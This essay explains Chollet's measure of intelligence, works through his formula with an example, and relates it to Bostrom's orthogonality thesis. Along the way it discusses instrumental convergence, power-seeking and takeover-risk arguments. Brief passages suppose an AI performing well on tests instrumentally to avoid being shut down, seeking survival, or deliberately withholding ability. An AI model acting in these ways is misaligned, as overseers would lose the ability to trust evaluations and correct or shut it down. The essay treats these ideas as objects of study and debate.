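# Chollet's Measure of Intelligence, Tasks Set from Outside, and the Orthogonality Thesis

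## Background: a definition of intelligence and a thesis about goals

Researchers in artificial intelligence have never agreed on what intelligence is, or on how to tell whether one machine has more of it than another. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher then at Google, proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

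Seven years earlier, in a paper on what a highly intelligent machine would want, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had put forward the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about a system's goals, whereas Chollet's definition is about how well a system learns. They are connected because anyone who measures intelligence in Chollet's way has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as doing them well, without any input from the machine being tested.

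### Skill and intelligence

Chollet created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, in 2015. He later co-founded the AI company Ndea and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC benchmarks, which apply his definition of intelligence. In 2019, he was bothered that his field still judged machines by their skill at particular tasks, most visibly games. The old example was chess, which many researchers in the 1970s thought required all of rational thought. They expected that a machine able to beat the best human player would have to plan, reason and learn as people do. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a fixed program that searched through possible moves. According to Chollet, researchers learned how to build a chess program but hardly anything new about human thought.

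People easily mistake a machine's skill for general ability because inferring one from the other works for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with a mind that could have learned many other things. The player's skill is therefore good evidence of general ability. A machine can reach the same standard in a way no person could, and then its skill is not evidence of general ability.

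Chollet describes two such routes, and says that each lets a developer "buy" skill. The first is built-in knowledge, which he calls priors. An engineer works out how to do the task and writes the answer into the program. The intelligence involved was the engineer's, and the program has no more of it than the paper a proof is written on. The second route is training data. A simple lookup table can store situations with good responses and answer any new situation with the response stored for the most similar one. It barely generalizes, but with unlimited data it could master any video game, because its designer need only fill it densely enough that every situation is close to a stored one.

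His recent example was OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also played a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Chollet knew of no use outside board games, as of 2019, for AlphaGo, the program DeepMind had built to master Go.

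Chollet meant his definition to keep a system from counting as intelligent merely because it had extensive priors or experience. He defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while it learns. Generalization difficulty is, roughly, how far a task demands something other than what was good enough during training.

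Suppose Anna and Ben sit down to an unfamiliar card game. They start with the same knowledge, neither was told beforehand which game it would be, and each plays twenty hands. If Anna now wins most of her games and Ben still loses most of his, Anna has shown more intelligence by Chollet's definition, because she gained more skill from the same knowledge and practice. If Ben then plays another two thousand hands and catches up, their skill is equal, but Anna still counts as more intelligent because Ben needed about a hundred times the practice. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the foundation's introduction to its benchmarks, reduces the definition to how quickly you can learn new skills. That summary is fair as long as it takes account of priors, meaning what the learner brings to the task. If Ben had already played similar card games for years, he might have learned faster than Anna without being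 any more intelligent.

One card game would not settle much, so the definition includes a scope, the range of tasks over which the evaluator measures. People find a near-shortest route through a small set of points on a map almost effortlessly, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. Chollet takes cases like this as a sign that human intelligence, too, is general only within limits. He also holds that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", and he chooses the tasks that matter to human beings. Here he disagrees with the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wanted a single absolute scale for every kind of intelligence. In 2007 they had summarized some seventy definitions as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

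Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use, and he did not claim that his was the only correct one. Researchers still use it. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), again equates intelligence with efficiency.

### The orthogonality thesis

Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, like the two axes of a graph. Bostrom puts intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and nearly every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist. One such agent is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Another such machine has the goal of calculating the decimals of pi forever, and a third has the goal of making as many paperclips as it can. The paperclip maximizer has become the stock example.

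Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which does not include wisdom or sensible aims. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with ordinary concern for his own future pains and pleasures, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man may still be superb at planning for the life he prefers, and the orthogonality thesis uses "intelligence" only in that sense.

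The main reason to believe the orthogonality thesis is that the search for a good plan can serve any end. Bostrom finds further support in David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning alone could not supply a new goal. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. For example, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motives its beliefs produced. Bostrom includes the words "more or less" in the thesis because he allows exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

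The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, rather than instrumental goals, which it wants as a means to something else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes staying alive as perhaps the most obvious instrumental goal, because a dead agent cannot achieve goals such as fetching coffee or making paperclips.

The orthogonality thesis covers only final goals. Intelligence does affect instrumental goals, because a better planner finds more ways to achieve its final ones. Bostrom pairs orthogonality with the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue many of the same means, such as survival, resources, better technology and the protection of their final goals from change. A machine might therefore do science without any curiosity, because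 the results help it make paperclips. An observer who saw only the science would learn little about its final goal.

### What is possible, what is easy and what is likely

Writers do not all mean the same thing when they say that the thesis is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is the claim that, for any goal an agent could pursue at all, some possible agent pursues it. (No agent could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd.) One possible design for each goal is enough, so the weak form can be true even if some particular kind of AI can care only about its own reward signal.

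The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining aliens who offer humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, and according to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well. The strong form would be false if wanting paperclips required a defect that kept the agent from noticing how pointless its project was and also made it a worse thinker. The weak form would still hold, because an agent with that defect would still be pursuing paperclips.

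Neither form has any bearing on which machines people will build, because that depends on what developers want, how training works and which goals are easy to instill. Bostrom notes in a footnote that although most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked. Elsewhere in the same paper he suggests that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He may be right, but the thesis itself does not imply which goals are easier to instill.

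The name probably causes some of the trouble, because readers who take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" may treat a machine's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, which would make human-friendly goals very unlikely. Developers do not choose goals at random, and most want their machines to be harmless. How well they can achieve this is an empirical question.

### Why the thesis matters for AI risk

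The orthogonality thesis matters in arguments about risk because, if it is true, a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous will not necessarily have good aims that keep it from doing harm. Yudkowsky attaches two practical propositions to the thesis: people can build a well-meaning AI, and they can also try and fail, in which case the AI will not become well-meaning on its own.

Getting from there to catastrophe requires several more premises, which Tarsney sets out. One is that most final goals would give an agent reason to seek power. Another is that developers would find it hard to be sure, before releasing a new agent, that training had removed this tendency. This premise draws on orthogonality, since an agent's intelligence does not guarantee its aims, and on the separate claim that it is difficult to give an agent the intended values. The last is that a power-seeking agent with superhuman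 abilities would endanger humanity. Tarsney defends only part of the premise about power, and he is unsure how strong the whole argument is. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad doubt that anyone has properly supported even that premise. One can therefore accept orthogonality and still think the danger is small.

Many versions of the argument add a claim about speed. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better machines than people can. In the passage that Gizmodo reprints, Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell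 them how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop this proviso, even though it is where the machine's goals come into his argument. If machines improved that fast, there might be little time to correct whatever final goals they started with.

In a 2017 essay, Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, arguing that those who believe in it misunderstand what intelligence is. He has also doubted the case for catastrophic risk. His definition of intelligence is therefore relevant to the debate on both points.

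*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, describes Chollet's as indifferent to whether a system sets goals for itself. Even if an evaluator can measure intelligence without asking what a system wants, that does not prove Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are independent. A measurement can leave out something that is still related to what it measures. A bathroom scale, for example, gives a person's weight without any reference to height, even though tall people tend to weigh more.

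Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean an agent's ability to plan, while Chollet uses it to mean how efficiently an agent learns. A machine that got all its skill from training on data could rank low on Chollet's scale and still plan well enough to do a great deal of damage. Chollet's doubts about AI risk may follow from his definition of intelligence, or they may rest on further assumptions about where goals come from and how machines improve.

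## How Chollet's formula works and where goals enter it

Comparing two learners by Chollet's definition requires numbers for how much each one knew at the start, how much it took in while practicing, and how far the task demanded something that practice had not shown. The second part of the 2019 paper defines these quantities and combines them in a formula. The formula is hard to read because it covers every kind of task at once, so an example helps. Suppose a puzzle uses a grid of colored squares, where touching squares of the same color form an object. The solver has to return the grid with only the largest object left on it, and has to work out this rule from a few practice grids without being told.

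### Tasks, learners and skill programs

Chollet builds a task out of four parts. A task state records how things stand, such as where the pieces are in a chess game. A situation generator uses that state to produce what the solver must respond to next, which in the grid puzzle is a new grid. A scoring function takes the situation and the solver's response and returns a number for how good the response was. It also returns feedback, which may contain the whole score, part of it, information about an earlier response, or nothing. An update rule changes the task state after each response. In chess, every move changes the board, while in the grid puzzle a wrong answer doesn't affect the next grid.

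The learner, or intelligent system, has three parts: a state that holds what it has learned, a rule for updating that state, and a generator that writes skill programs. A skill program takes in situations and returns responses, such as moves in a chess game or colors for the cells of a grid. If engineers train a neural network to play a video game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. Chollet thinks AI researchers have long confused the two and attributed the intelligence of the process to the program it produced.

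In each round of training, the situation generator produces a grid, and the intelligent system writes a new skill program without having seen the grid. The scoring function grades the program's answer and gives feedback, and then the intelligent system and the task both update their states. When the situation generator ends the training, the system writes a final program, which should do well on unseen grids. Chollet calls the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. The same system may go through many different curricula for one task, because chance and the system's own responses can both affect which grids appear.

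The evaluation phase tests that last program on a separate series of situations. The intelligent system takes no further part and receives no feedback. A program's skill is the average total score it would get over infinitely many evaluations. Chollet warns against comparing this phase to a child taking a school test, because the child keeps thinking and adapting during the test. In his formalism, a school test would belong to the training phase, as a part without feedback. The evaluation phase only measures how much skill the intelligent system had produced by a given moment.

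The formula simplifies by assuming that the system starts every task afresh, with only its built-in knowledge. People, by contrast, bring what they learned in one game to the next. Chollet says the definitions can be extended to lifelong learning, but he does not work this out.

The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* questions whether all this apparatus is necessary, since one could set broader tasks instead of separating learners from skill programs. An example of a broader task is "here are some examples of a new category, now classify the next one". This would work just as well for measuring skill. But the formula also compares what the learner started with to what it produced, which is much easier when the learner and its product have separate names.

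### Measuring knowledge by the length of programs

Chollet measures knowledge with algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a very short program can print it. For a long string of random coin tosses, there is usually no program much shorter than the string itself.

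Algorithmic complexity also has a relative version, the length of the shortest program that prints one string when it can consult another. For example, a program that prints the second edition of a dictionary must contain roughly the whole book in compressed form, but if it can consult the first edition, it only needs to contain the changes. Chollet writes the complexity of a string s as H(s), and its complexity given another string t as H(s|t). Programs are strings too, so he can use the same idea to measure how much of one program is already present in another.

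Researchers have written out the rules of real grid puzzles as programs. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses an existing programming language designed for ARC, which has 160 basic functions, along with 400 human-written programs, one for each training puzzle. Some of the functions find objects or recolor them, and one, called argmax, picks the item with the highest value of some property. In this language, a program for "keep the largest object" needs only a few instructions to find the objects, pick the largest, and put it on a blank grid. The 400 programs are correct, but each rule can be written in many ways, and the formula requires the shortest program.

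Generalization difficulty compares two programs. The first is the shortest that would have performed perfectly in the training situations. The second, which this report calls the solution, is the shortest that reaches the required skill level in evaluation.

Generalization difficulty, or GD, is the share of the solution that is still missing when the training program is available for free:

GD = H(solution | training program) / H(solution)

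Suppose the largest object in every training grid happens to be blue. "Keep the blue object" would work perfectly in training, and may be a shorter rule than "keep the largest object", but it fails in evaluation when the largest object is red. Someone who has the blue rule still has to add the part about size, so GD is above zero. If the training rule already works in evaluation, GD is zero.

Chollet gives an example with points on a line. The point at −0.75 is labeled False and the point at 0.15 is labeled True. The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are True. But a third point, at −0.1, is also True. A program that stored the earlier points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labeled it correctly, though that program is longer. He concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program, and that the shortest program for the past leaves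 out whatever the past did not require.

This seems to contradict Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation of the evidence. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* first treats it as odd for that reason, but then suggests that with only three examples, a program that stores part of the answers might be shorter than one that contains the real rule.

The formula uses a second version of GD, in which the learner's initial state is also available for free. Chollet calls it developer-aware, because it takes account of whatever the developer built in. A puzzle that requires a new idea from one system may require nothing new from another whose programmer foresaw it. (His prose describes GD as the fraction of the solution that the training program explains, but his equation gives the fraction it leaves unexplained. Only the equation fits his remark that GD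 is zero when the training program is good enough.)

Priors, or P, are the share of the solution that the learner has before training:

P = [H(solution) − H(solution | initial system)] / H(solution)

Only relevant knowledge counts. A system that stores an encyclopedia of birds pays almost nothing for it on a grid puzzle.

P also limits GD. A program that can consult both the initial system and the training program never needs to be much longer than one that can consult only the initial system, because it can ignore the training program. GD therefore cannot be much more than 1 − P. If an engineer builds nine tenths of the solution into a system, its GD on that task is at most about 0.1. More priors thus increase the score's denominator and also limit its numerator, which is how the formula accounts for developers who gain skill through built-in knowledge.

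Experience, or E, adds up what the learner could have gained in each round. For every round, Chollet takes the part of the solution that the learner still lacks and subtracts the part it would still lack if it made perfect use of the new data. He sums these differences and divides by H(solution). Noise and information the learner has already absorbed add nothing to E. Information it failed to absorb counts again each time it reappears, so E can exceed 1, unlike P. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from ten rounds and a slow learner needs another ninety of the same kind, the last ninety add nothing to the fast learner's E, while all hundred add to the slow learner's.

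### The formula

With these quantities in place, Chollet defines the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks as follows:

**Intelligence = average over tasks in scope of [ ω · θ · Σ P_C · GD / (P + E) ]**

The sum, Σ, covers every curriculum that leads the system to a program with enough skill.

| Symbol | Meaning | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ω | Task value: how much skill at the task matters | The evaluator's choice |
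| θ | Skill threshold: how much skill counts as solving the task | The evaluator's choice |
| P_C | Probability that the system goes through curriculum C | The task and the system |
| GD | Share of the solution missing from both the training program and the initial system | The task, the curriculum and the system |
| P | Share of the solution present in the initial system | The task and the system |
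| E | Relevant new information during training, relative to the size of the solution | The task, the curriculum and the system |

The fraction at the end is the most important part of the formula. It divides generalization by information, much as a car's fuel economy divides distance by fuel. Chollet calls intelligence a kind of "conversion rate" between information about some situations and the ability to handle others. The probabilities lower the scores of unreliable learners. If a system fails to reach the threshold in one training run out of ten, the failed runs add nothing to the sum.

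Chollet also gives a version of the formula that replaces the fixed skill threshold with the best skill a system can reach. He expects the threshold version to be more useful, since people with a job to do usually want good enough performance at a low cost.

Chollet's formula averages over the tasks in a system's scope, which by his definition contains only tasks that have some value and that the system can learn. A task it could never learn therefore drops out of the average instead of lowering it, and a system that could learn only one task might score higher than one that could learn a thousand. For this reason, he requires that a comparison use a scope both systems share and a skill level both can reach. He also recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, because in practice nobody can quantify priors exactly.

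### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator gives the largest-object puzzle a value of ω = 1 and requires a skill of θ = 0.8, which here means solving 80 percent of new grids. The system reaches that level with probability 0.9, and for simplicity all the successful curricula are alike. GD is 0.6. The system begins with a fifth of the solution, so P = 0.2, and takes in twice as much during training, so E = 0.4. Its score is

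1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.72

A slower learner has the same priors and reaches the same skill equally often, but has to see the same information several times before it sticks. Its E is 1.0, and its score is

1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.36

The two learners may end up with identical skill programs, but the slower one gets half the score because it needed twice as much information in total.

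Now the evaluator reverses the standard of success for the first system. The grids stay the same, but the right answer is to keep the smallest object. Suppose the system's designers had given it tools for picking out large objects and hardly anything for small ones. P falls to 0.05 and E rises to 0.95. GD rises as well, to 0.75, because the initial system now contains less that would help to turn the training program into the solution. The score is

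1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.54

The formula works equally well with either goal, but the score may differ. The difference here reflects this system's starting point, and a system with better tools for small objects might score higher on the second puzzle than on the first. An evaluator who included both puzzles in the scope and valued them equally would average the two scores and get 0.63. One who considered small objects worthless would set the second puzzle's value to zero, leaving a score of 0.72.

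People's performance can also depend on the goal. In *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"* (2006), Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod tested the contrast between short and long routes that Chollet uses as evidence of human specialization. Untrained adults reliably beat simple algorithms at finding the shortest tour through as many as 60 points. In two experiments, they were significantly worse at finding the longest tour. If they had relied on general spatial intelligence, they should have been equally good at both. Both tasks use the same kind of points and map, so the difference comes from the goal. The experiments measured how well people performed, though, not how efficiently they learned, so they illustrate a difference in priors better than a difference in intelligence as Chollet defines it.

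### Three places where goals enter

**The scoring function.** Whoever writes the scoring function decides what the task is for. The function has no symbol of its own in the formula, but almost everything there depends on it, because it determines which program counts as the solution, and GD, P and E all refer to the solution. That is why switching from the largest object to the smallest changed three numbers at once. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes a related point about AI in general. If he builds a system for some purpose, then he, not the system, decides whether it has fulfilled that purpose, and he is part of the system's environment.

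**The task values.** The evaluator also gives each task a value for how much it matters. Chollet says these values set the "subjective frame of reference" of his definition. To measure human-like intelligence, an evaluator would put high values on tasks that matter to people and no value on tasks that do not. The skill threshold is subjective too. *On "On the Measure of Intelligence" by F. Chollet (2019)*, a summary of the paper, notes that people choose both the weights and the tasks they apply to.

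These values reflect how much an evaluator cares about a skill as a sign of intelligence, not whether the skill is good for anyone. Chollet requires that they never be negative and never decrease as skill at a task increases. An evaluator could therefore ignore skill at forging signatures, but could not subtract points for it. The values also don't depend on what the system cares about. If a machine wanted only to count grains of sand, an evaluator could still give sand-counting a value of zero and grid puzzles a value of one.

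In a note on the training phase, Chollet says he implicitly assumes that the "goal" of the intelligent system (IS) is to generate highly skilled programs. He adds, "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal." This assumption is harmless for much existing software. A training algorithm adjusts a network to get better scores because engineers wrote it that way, and "goal" is just a convenient description of what it does.

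The assumption matters more for a system that has goals of its own. Such a system might work out the puzzle's rule perfectly but prefer small objects, and so always submit the smallest one. Its skill at the task as set would be zero. It would never reach the threshold, so none of its training would count toward a score, and an evaluator who looked only at the result could not distinguish it from a system that had learned nothing. Another system might produce excellent programs because it wanted to, or because good results helped it get something else. All else being equal, its score would be the same either way, which is why people who argue about the orthogonality thesis find the measure interesting.

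In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) studied the problem of the contrary learner in Legg and Hutter's older, reward-based measure of intelligence. They allowed negative rewards as punishments, and for every agent they defined a counterpart that treats punishments as rewards and vice versa. They proved that if the background programming language is suitably symmetrical, the counterpart's score is exactly the negative of the original's. An agent that ignores rewards scores zero.

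A strongly negative score is thus a sign of ability. Getting every question wrong on a true-false test is as hard as getting every one right, and someone who does it may well have meant to. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider ignoring the minus sign, which they say would fit Bostrom's thesis more closely. They end up treating both versions as equally valid, the signed one as a measure of performance and the unsigned one as a measure of the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction. Chollet's formula has no negative range. An evaluator who suspected that a system was working toward the opposite goal could reverse the scoring function and retest the system, but would first have to guess that goal.

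### A human scope or every possible environment

Legg and Hutter gave a formula for machine intelligence twelve years before Chollet. In theirs, an agent interacts with an environment by taking actions and receiving observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, an agent does best by always guessing one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent should notice after a while and change its guess.

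Their measure adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1 by definition. K is the environment's algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as H. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. IBM's Deep Blue would get a very low score, since it does well in one fairly complicated environment and badly in almost all the others.

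Legg and Hutter's goals also come from outside the agent. They describe the goal as implicit in the environment, because the environment determines when rewards arrive. They considered building the goal into the agent, but this would have limited each agent to a single goal. They also considered explaining the goal in words, but many agents would not understand. So they settled on rewards, much as people train a dog with treats. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to get as much reward as it can, and in a broader sense its goal is whatever earns the reward. They concede that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract way without pursuing anything, but say that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

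The main difference is therefore who or what chooses the weights. Some weighting is unavoidable because, according to the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet cites, any two optimization methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Legg and Hutter favor simple environments, and say their measure is "in no way anthropocentric". Chollet favors tasks that matter to people, because he thinks those are the only ones researchers can meaningfully assess at present. A system that did very well in many environments of no interest to anyone might score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it would get no credit for them on Chollet's.

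Chollet and Legg and Hutter also disagree about efficiency. Legg and Hutter do not count it as part of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But they mean efficient use of computing resources, while Chollet's formula is about efficient use of information. Their views on information efficiency are closer, because an agent that learns quickly from its experience also tends to collect more reward on Legg and Hutter's measure.

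Legg and Hutter's scale is not entirely neutral, because an environment's complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it. They acknowledged that a different language can change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines and reasonable languages. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that this choice makes Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective." Alexander and Hutter point out that choosing a language in which chess is especially easy to program could even turn it into a measure of chess ability. Human preferences can thus enter both measures, although they are easier to overlook in Legg and Hutter's, where they have no symbol of their own as they do in Chollet's.

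Bennett thinks that Chollet's definition derives from Legg and Hutter's, and calls both highly subjective. Chollet says his approach is "a very different perspective". Bennett is right that the two definitions share mathematical tools, but his claim that both equate simplicity with generality describes Chollet's poorly. In Chollet's formalism, a system that always wrote the simplest program consistent with its training could succeed only at tasks with no generalization difficulty, and would get no credit for them.

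### What nobody can calculate

No one can work out the real values of GD, P and E for a system, because there is no general method for calculating algorithmic complexity. To see why, suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. With a few more lines, it could search through all strings and print the first one whose complexity was over a million bits. But the extended program would itself be much shorter than a million bits, and no program that short can print such a string.

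People can still find short programs that output a string, and the length of each one is an upper limit on the string's complexity. They generally cannot know how much shorter the shortest program is. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that no computable method can estimate complexity to within any fixed margin of error.

Chollet's measure of generalization difficulty (GD) also depends on the choice of programming language. As Chollet notes, changing the language alters a string's complexity by no more than a constant, but GD is a ratio, and adding a constant to both the numerator and the denominator can change it greatly. Gurevich imagines a task whose solution has a complexity of 100, of which only 1 is missing from the training program, so that GD is 0.01. In a language that added a million to every complexity, GD would be 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is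 almost 1, the maximum.

The grid puzzle shows how a change of language affects the scores. Suppose that the solution has a complexity of 100 bits, and that another language adds 100 bits to every complexity. GD rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while P and E fall by half, because the differences they measure stay the same but are divided by a larger total. The quick learner's score rises from 0.72 to 1.92, although the learner has not changed. The slow learner's score rises from 0.36 to 0.96, which is still half the quick learner's. A comparison between two systems on the same task can therefore stay the same under a change of language that makes the scores themselves meaningless. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable. The quick learner's result with the smallest object was three quarters of its result with the largest, and in the new language it is about two thirds. Real languages also would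 not add the same amount to every program. A language with a function for picking the largest item but none for the smallest would make the solution to the largest-object puzzle shorter than the solution to the smallest-object one.

Evaluators could agree on one language with as little built into it as possible, and Gurevich accepts this in principle. He still finds the formal part of Chollet's paper unconvincing. It contains no theorems, and he doubts that the approach rests on algorithmic complexity, though he thinks algorithmic complexity can serve as motivation and inspiration. Researchers seem to have used it this way. Chollet proposes that researchers work with a computable approximation, and his ARC puzzles control for priors and experience by design, without anyone calculating the formula.

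Another option is to build tasks whose difficulty is known from the start. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) describes a family of artificial worlds governed by combinations of rules. The experimenters keep some rules out of training, and the difficulty depends on how many and which ones. This makes generalization measurable, but only within that family. According to the paper, the first three levels test only new cases of a familiar kind, and the fourth is a small step toward the broader generalization that interests Chollet.

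Chollet also deliberately left computation, time, energy and risk out of the formula, though he lists them as further kinds of efficiency that others might want to add. He focused on information because he thought it the most useful for AI research in 2019. Risk matters particularly for animals, because exploring may teach them faster but also get them killed. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes learning efficiency as a definition that assumes unlimited data, computing resources and time. This is right about computing and time, which the formula omits, but wrong about data, since using more relevant data lowers the score.

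Chollet says his definition is not the "one true" definition of intelligence, and he did not design it to win broad agreement. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for his opinion, Valiant replied that Chollet has a model but wondered what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to, given how many things people mean by intelligence. Chollet can answer that it corresponds to efficient learning, which is worth measuring whatever one calls it. But then applying a conclusion about efficient learning to intelligence in Bostrom's sense requires a separate argument.

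## The case that the measure supports orthogonality

Chollet's formula still applies if an evaluator reverses the standard of success in a grid puzzle. Someone might conclude that intelligence in his sense can serve any goal, which would support Bostrom's thesis. No author appears to have argued this in print. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* comes closest. It remarks that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, but it draws no conclusion about which goals an intelligent system could have. Alexander and Hutter connected the orthogonality thesis with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, not Chollet's. The argument here is therefore a reconstruction, in the strongest form Chollet's definition seems to allow.

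### From replaceable scoring functions to final goals

1. A system's score depends on how efficiently it gains skill at whatever the scoring function rewards.
2. An evaluator can replace the scoring function without changing the definition of intelligence.
3. So a high score does not imply that the system has any particular final goal.

The first premise follows directly from the formula. If the scoring function rewards keeping the largest object, the system gets credit for learning to do that. The evaluator's task values and skill threshold also matter, but neither depends on the system's goals. The premise does need one small restriction. The task must be learnable, and there is nothing to learn if the scoring function assigns points at random.

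Replacing the scoring function leaves the definition of intelligence unchanged but can change a system's score. In the worked example, the first system's score fell from 0.72 to 0.54 when the evaluator began rewarding the smallest object. The argument depends only on the formula working the same way whichever object is rewarded, and so giving no goal a special place.

The conclusion is correct if "imply" refers to logical deduction, because nobody can deduce a system's final goals from the formula and a high score. But a measure can leave out something that is connected with what it measures. If machines could learn efficiently only when they had certain final goals, high scores would always go together with those goals, even though the formula doesn't include them. Bostrom's thesis rules out such a connection, so his supporters have to show that efficient learners with all sorts of final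 goals are possible.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that the usual arguments for orthogonality prove too much, because they would equally show that some highly intelligent minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The argument from scoring functions is open to the same objection. An evaluator could reward the answer 5, and a good learner would soon give it every time without necessarily believing it. Similarly, a learner that makes paperclips for points has learned how to make them, but this does not show that any learner could want paperclips for their own sake.

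Yudkowsky replies that wanting paperclips and believing false arithmetic have different effects on an agent. An engineer who thought that 2 + 2 = 5 would build bridges that fell down. An agent that wanted paperclips could still know as well as anyone which actions lead to more of them, and could do the necessary science. This seems right, but it is a claim about how goals and knowledge interact inside an agent, and it does not follow from Chollet's formula.

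### Why a good score does not reveal a motive

Suppose Anna, Ben and a machine all attempt the same grid puzzles. Anna enjoys puzzles, Ben is being paid, and the machine wants to run a paperclip factory and expects a good result to help it get the job. If all three start with the same relevant knowledge, see the same practice grids and learn equally well from them, the formula gives them the same score. A high score requires a system to act on the task it was given, but its reason for doing so doesn't enter the calculation.

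Scoring well is an instrumental goal for Ben and the machine, even if all high scorers share it. An agent with almost any final goal could have a reason to do well on a test if people used the results to decide which systems to keep running.

Low scores are harder to interpret, because a system may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from willingness. They asked eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five that were each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. The models could measure the blocks, but each measurement contained random error, so a careful builder would measure each block several times and average the results. In a separate task, the researchers asked the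 models only to estimate the height of a block. They used those results to simulate how tall each model's towers would be if it measured as well while building.

Their measure of goal-directedness is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Two blocks picked at random make a tower that averages 15 centimeters. If a model can measure well enough to average 17 but its towers average 16, its goal-directedness is one half. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has. Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat. The tests date from March and April 2025, and newer models may use their abilities more fully. The method still shows that a test result alone does not separate a system's ability from how fully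 the system uses it.

Everitt and colleagues measured how fully a model used its abilities toward the goal in its instructions. A model could score a perfect 1 whether it built towers for their own sake or to please its users, so the score would not identify its final goal.

### Armstrong's construction

A more direct way to defend orthogonality is to describe how an intelligent agent with an arbitrary goal could exist. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, attempted this in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He uses "intelligence" to mean an ability to achieve goals in varied situations, regardless of the agent's internal process. He concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others would be unworkable, such as a goal so complicated that the agent needs twenty years to check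 what it is. He argues that, with those exceptions, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

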